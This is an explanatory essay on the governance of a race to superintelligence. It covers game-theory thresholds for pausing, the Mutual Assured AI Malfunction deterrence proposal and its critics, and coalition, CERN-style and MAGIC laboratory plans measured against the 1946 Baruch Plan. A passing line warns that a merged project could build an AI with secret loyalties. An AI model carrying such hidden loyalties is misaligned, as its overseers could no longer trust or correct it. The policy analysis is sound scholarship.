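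*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

Here σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. For two equally matched states, the formulas give these values:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
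| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both pause if they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, in which the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A smaller prize or a less predictable contest makes a pause easier.

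When one side has a lead, the two sides stop racing at different values of *C*. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the other settings from the top row, the leader pauses once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever the other side does, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between those values "Subversion", because the leader's caution gives the laggard its chance. An American government that expected to be the cautious leader would find this the most worrying part of the model.

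These thresholds look low, since most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. This is partly because a state that "pauses" in the model can still build superintelligence first, and if it does, it wins safely. Under a real moratorium, neither side would win. The thresholds also depend on the 15% risk figure, which is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. With a risk of 5%, the top-row threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

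In practice, leaders act on how severe they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be severe is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. These are thin evidence of what a government would give up. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

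### Deterrence instead of a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear war, but they do not begin with a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project for assuming that rivals would do nothing while the United States built something that put them at its mercy. They argue that rivals would respond, and could locate the project by the large data centres it would need.

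"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Suppose Washington handed its AI research to thousands of AI systems working without people, a step the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Beijing would find out through espionage. It might respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If Washington foresaw this response, it would not start, and Beijing would be deterred in the same way.

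Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, and they deny advocating attacks. They also suggest how to keep that dynamic stable, so the paper is advice as well as a forecast. They treat AI as a matter of national security and want the West to keep its lead and the United States to compete with China, but they reject the attempt to turn that lead into a monopoly on superintelligence. They want any states that eventually build superintelligence to do so slowly and under multilateral supervision.

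### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a missile. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such trigger, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that drawing the line at fully automated research would be too late, because superintelligence might follow before anyone could react. Abecassis would draw it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and accept losing some of AI's benefits.

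In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence can work with vague thresholds. American generals, for example, have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. The comparison is imperfect because a cyberattack causes a blackout on a particular day, while AI takes over research gradually. A rival would have to decide when that gradual progress had become an emergency.

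A state would also have to see its rival's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to conceal training or spread it across many sites. MIRI argues that the plan is circular because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily and that most labs guard their information badly. They also say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on good visibility more than most policies do, because governments would have to attack based on what they see.

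Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation noticed that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If a project cost $100 billion and had a one in ten chance of surviving sabotage, it would still be worth starting for a government that valued success at more than $1 trillion. Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay projects, since developers can rebuild and go back to saved work. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both carried on.

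Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would press on at any cost, but they argue MAIM would be useful even if one did. The threat would push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend on protection instead of research. If it refused all talks, others would learn what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race down rather than prevent it.

The critics' most serious worry is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI projects would be empty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Rehman and his colleagues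 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They say the danger of escalation comes from building superintelligence, and that a series of escalating responses known in advance gives both sides more chances to back down than an unmanaged crisis would. They expect norms to adapt once officials grasp the stakes. For now, governments regard training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, so a state that acted on the new norm before its rival accepted it would look like the attacker.

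Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence. They think it might gain time, but not permanently, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without giant data centres. Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, an idea they take from the developments that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is in tension with MAIM, whose defenders warn states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to race.

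## A national programme compared with a shared international laboratory

Deterrence would leave each country with its own AI project. Other critics of a race want countries to share one. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the phrase for very different arrangements.

In a national programme, one state builds AGI in secret and answers to nobody else. In an allied coalition, friendly states pool their money, chips and researchers and keep rivals out. A laboratory on CERN's model would be jointly governed and would publish its results, but others could still do the same research elsewhere. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a closed international body that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States could also agree that nobody may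 build superintelligence, without setting up a laboratory at all.

The coalition column below follows "Intelsat for AGI", a detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| | National programme | Allied coalition | CERN-style laboratory | MAGIC | Ban on superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
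| Who belongs? | One state | A few allies, with others on lesser terms | Allies or all states | All states that sign, though few do the research | Ideally every state able to build it |
| Who commands? | Its government | The United States, with allied consent on major decisions | The members jointly | The members, by rules not yet written | Nobody; states check one another |
| What is published? | Very little | Very little | Most results | Results that pass a safety review | Other AI research, as now |
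| Who holds the weights? | The state or its contractors | The project, with the keys split among founders | The laboratory, or everyone if it publishes them | The laboratory | There are none |
| Is development elsewhere banned? | No | Among members; outsiders lose AI trade | No | Yes, above a computing limit | Yes |
| Who benefits? | Whoever the state chooses | Investors and cooperative outsiders | The members, and readers of its research | All members | Everyone avoids the risk and forgoes the gains |

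### Allies under American leadership

Aschenbrenner's plan is closer to a coalition than its reputation suggests. *Situational Awareness* describes an inner alliance like the one formed by the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their countries' resources to build the bomb, and not to use it against each other or, without the other's consent, against anyone else. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other democracies for their industry. He thinks allies would also help check how the United States used superintelligence.

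He proposes offering all other countries, including non-democracies, a deal like Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The American-led coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack these countries. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dual-use applications.

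Neither precedent is very encouraging. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of weapons information with Britain, which then built its own bomb. Atoms for Peace led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, notes that countries such as India and Pakistan received help with peaceful nuclear programmes and later made weapons. AI might be easier to share safely, because a country can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights. But the country can also train its own models on that model's answers, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models.

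Forethought's plan gives allies firmer rights. It borrows from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The founders signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the enabling law. It gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40%.

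In the AI version, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that refrain from racing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, which would not get votes. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but choosing the developer, deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

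If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost all the other founders' votes to reach two thirds, unless outside shareholders supported it. If only the founders' shares voted, as might happen at the start, it would hold 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. The rule that six of the nine founders must agree would then be the only real check on it.

Forethought also wants half the data centres outside the United States, kill switches that every founder can use, and encrypted weights that no country can unlock alone. These measures are meant to stop Washington from seizing the project once AGI has been built. They protect a stored model better than a running one, and the kill switches would have to work even if a government controlled the data centre. Forethought says it does not currently intend to continue the line of work behind most of the research in *The International AGI Project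 Series* (2026), which includes this plan.

### An open laboratory and a closed one

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Members could accept this openness because particle physics experiments gave none of them a weapon, and they had a reason to share because the machines were so expensive. The expense of an AI laboratory would also give states a reason to share one, but its results could give them a weapon.

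Hausenloy and his co-authors cite CERN as an example of a collaboration with exclusive control of its facilities. But other countries are free to build a particle collider if they can pay for it, while MAGIC would need a law banning competitors. MAGIC would also be more like Los Alamos than CERN because it would isolate its computers from the internet, monitor its scientists' lives and threaten them with prison for revealing secrets.

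Members would order cloud companies to block any training run outside the laboratory above 10²⁴ operations. They would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that did not sign. The limit was low even in 2023, at about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Forethought proposes a limit a thousand times higher, 10²⁷, and would allow larger runs with permission. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that any limit would have to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing.

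Unlike a crash programme, MAGIC would first try to build systems that matched existing models and could be proved safe. Its researchers would build more capable systems only after that succeeded, and if the proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development was safe.

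Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence that the safer designs they want are possible, and that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Some safety research could also be dangerous. For example, a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model would make the largest models much more powerful if it leaked. To address this, they would let every country join the ban and share the benefits, but let only vetted researchers see the most sensitive work.

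They do not propose a voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They also leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

### The plans of 1946

The United States once offered to give up a monopoly of this kind. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson endorsed a plan from a panel chaired by David Lilienthal and advised by Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own all the "dangerous" parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to enrichment plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), and countries could pursue peaceful uses under licence.

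The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the plan relied on ownership more than on inspections. If only the authority may mine uranium, inspectors who find a national mine do not need to work out what it is for. The panel also wanted the authority to do leading research itself, because inspectors who fell behind would not recognise a new threat.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the control system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards.

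Neither government changed its position. The Americans feared the Soviet army in Europe and would not give up their bombs without reliable controls. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and one of its diplomats privately told an aide to Baruch that it wanted no outside interference or control. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

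Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Dropping Baruch's veto clause would therefore probably not have saved the plan, although Summerscales says the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the earlier version. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against concluding too much from a single case.

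The dispute over who goes first would return with AI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement to stop now would preserve its lead, and China might object for the same reason that the Soviet Union did. Chips would take the place of uranium as the material to control. In 1946 experts thought that good uranium ore was rare, but within about a decade prospectors had found so much that nobody could hope to own all the mines. Better algorithms could similarly undermine control of chips by reducing the number of chips needed.

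Zaidi and Dafoe give other reasons, besides private ownership and civilian uses, why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. No disaster has demonstrated its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more warheads, whereas more capable AI may always be worth having. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

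### Checking for cheats

MAGIC and a ban on superintelligence would both need a way to detect secret projects. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that states rarely limit their arms, despite the expense of arming, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies. An inspector who enters a data centre to check the size of a training run might also learn which military systems run there. States will not reach an agreement if no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough.

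Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that make this trade-off worse. Inspectors have to look more closely when its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and a closer look reveals more when the technology is built deeply into a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all of it to succeed.

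Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty against superintelligence. They argue that the data centres would be too large to hide, as they also argued about a secret race, and that no economy depends on superintelligence because nobody has built it. States could keep their military AI in separate buildings. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls inside the chips could catch some of the violations that satellites missed, and that might be enough in a trust dilemma. They accept that detecting violations would become harder if training no longer needed giant data centres.

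Companies also build enormous data centres to train commercial models, and from orbit these look like data centres for a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman pass over this problem too quickly. Inspectors could measure compliance with a limit on computing, but a limit low enough to be safe might also stop the next generation of commercial products. The treaty would then restrict ordinary business, and checking it would mean looking inside companies' buildings. A ban on superintelligence would still be easier to verify than rules for every military use of AI, though probably by less than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

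### What a joint laboratory could gain and lose

A laboratory that the United States and China ran together could make each less afraid that the other was about to win. Its staff could then stop for several months after a worrying test without losing the race to a rival. A coalition of allies could get some of the same benefit by pooling enough resources to build a long lead, as Forethought hopes. But a stronger Western project that excluded China would probably alarm Beijing more than a purely American one. To reduce this danger, Forethought proposes inviting China to join later and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group.

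In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) doubts that a CERN for AI could keep its secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. He also thinks it might be too slow to compete with companies or a national project, and points out that it would not stop them from continuing. Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union from starting a rival network, though that network stayed small.

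These objections are strongest if development continues elsewhere. If a ban prevents that, slowness does little harm and may even be the purpose. Spying by members also matters less, since they already share in the work, though theft by outsiders would still be dangerous. The weight of the objections therefore depends largely on the ban, and Bostrom sees little political will for one. If that changed, he writes, governments might equally accept his own proposal, in which people and states around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He argues that this would be quicker to set up because it relies on existing property law.

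Official proposals are much more modest. Bostrom cites the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which proposed a scientific panel, better coordination and help for countries with less expertise. In mid-2025 he knew of no leading AGI project run by an international organisation.

A successful joint laboratory could also become too powerful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western developers would probably do more harm than good. A merger would leave fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing, make it easier for someone to build an AI with secret loyalties, and deprive customers of the benefits of competition. A worldwide monopoly would raise the same worry more strongly because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues, the first project to build AGI might be able to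 decide what happens next for the whole world.

Forethought replied in 2026 that countries sharing control would each fear losing it and would insist on safeguards. It therefore tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to an American project, though it remains unsure whether well-regulated private companies would be better than either. This preference is consistent with its earlier conclusion, which compared one project with several.

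A joint laboratory could also fall apart. A member that left would take home its scientists and what they had learned, and could seize any data centres on its territory. A simple ban would leave less to seize, but it would give countries fewer reasons to stay, because it would not offer the medical and scientific discoveries that MAGIC is meant to provide to its members. The ban's inspectors might also fall behind, as the 1946 plan warned.

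A national programme could also prepare for an agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a programme have a team developing ways to verify limits on AI, and a plan for what to do if it discovers unacceptable risks. The United States would still have to persuade rivals to trust inspection tools it had designed.
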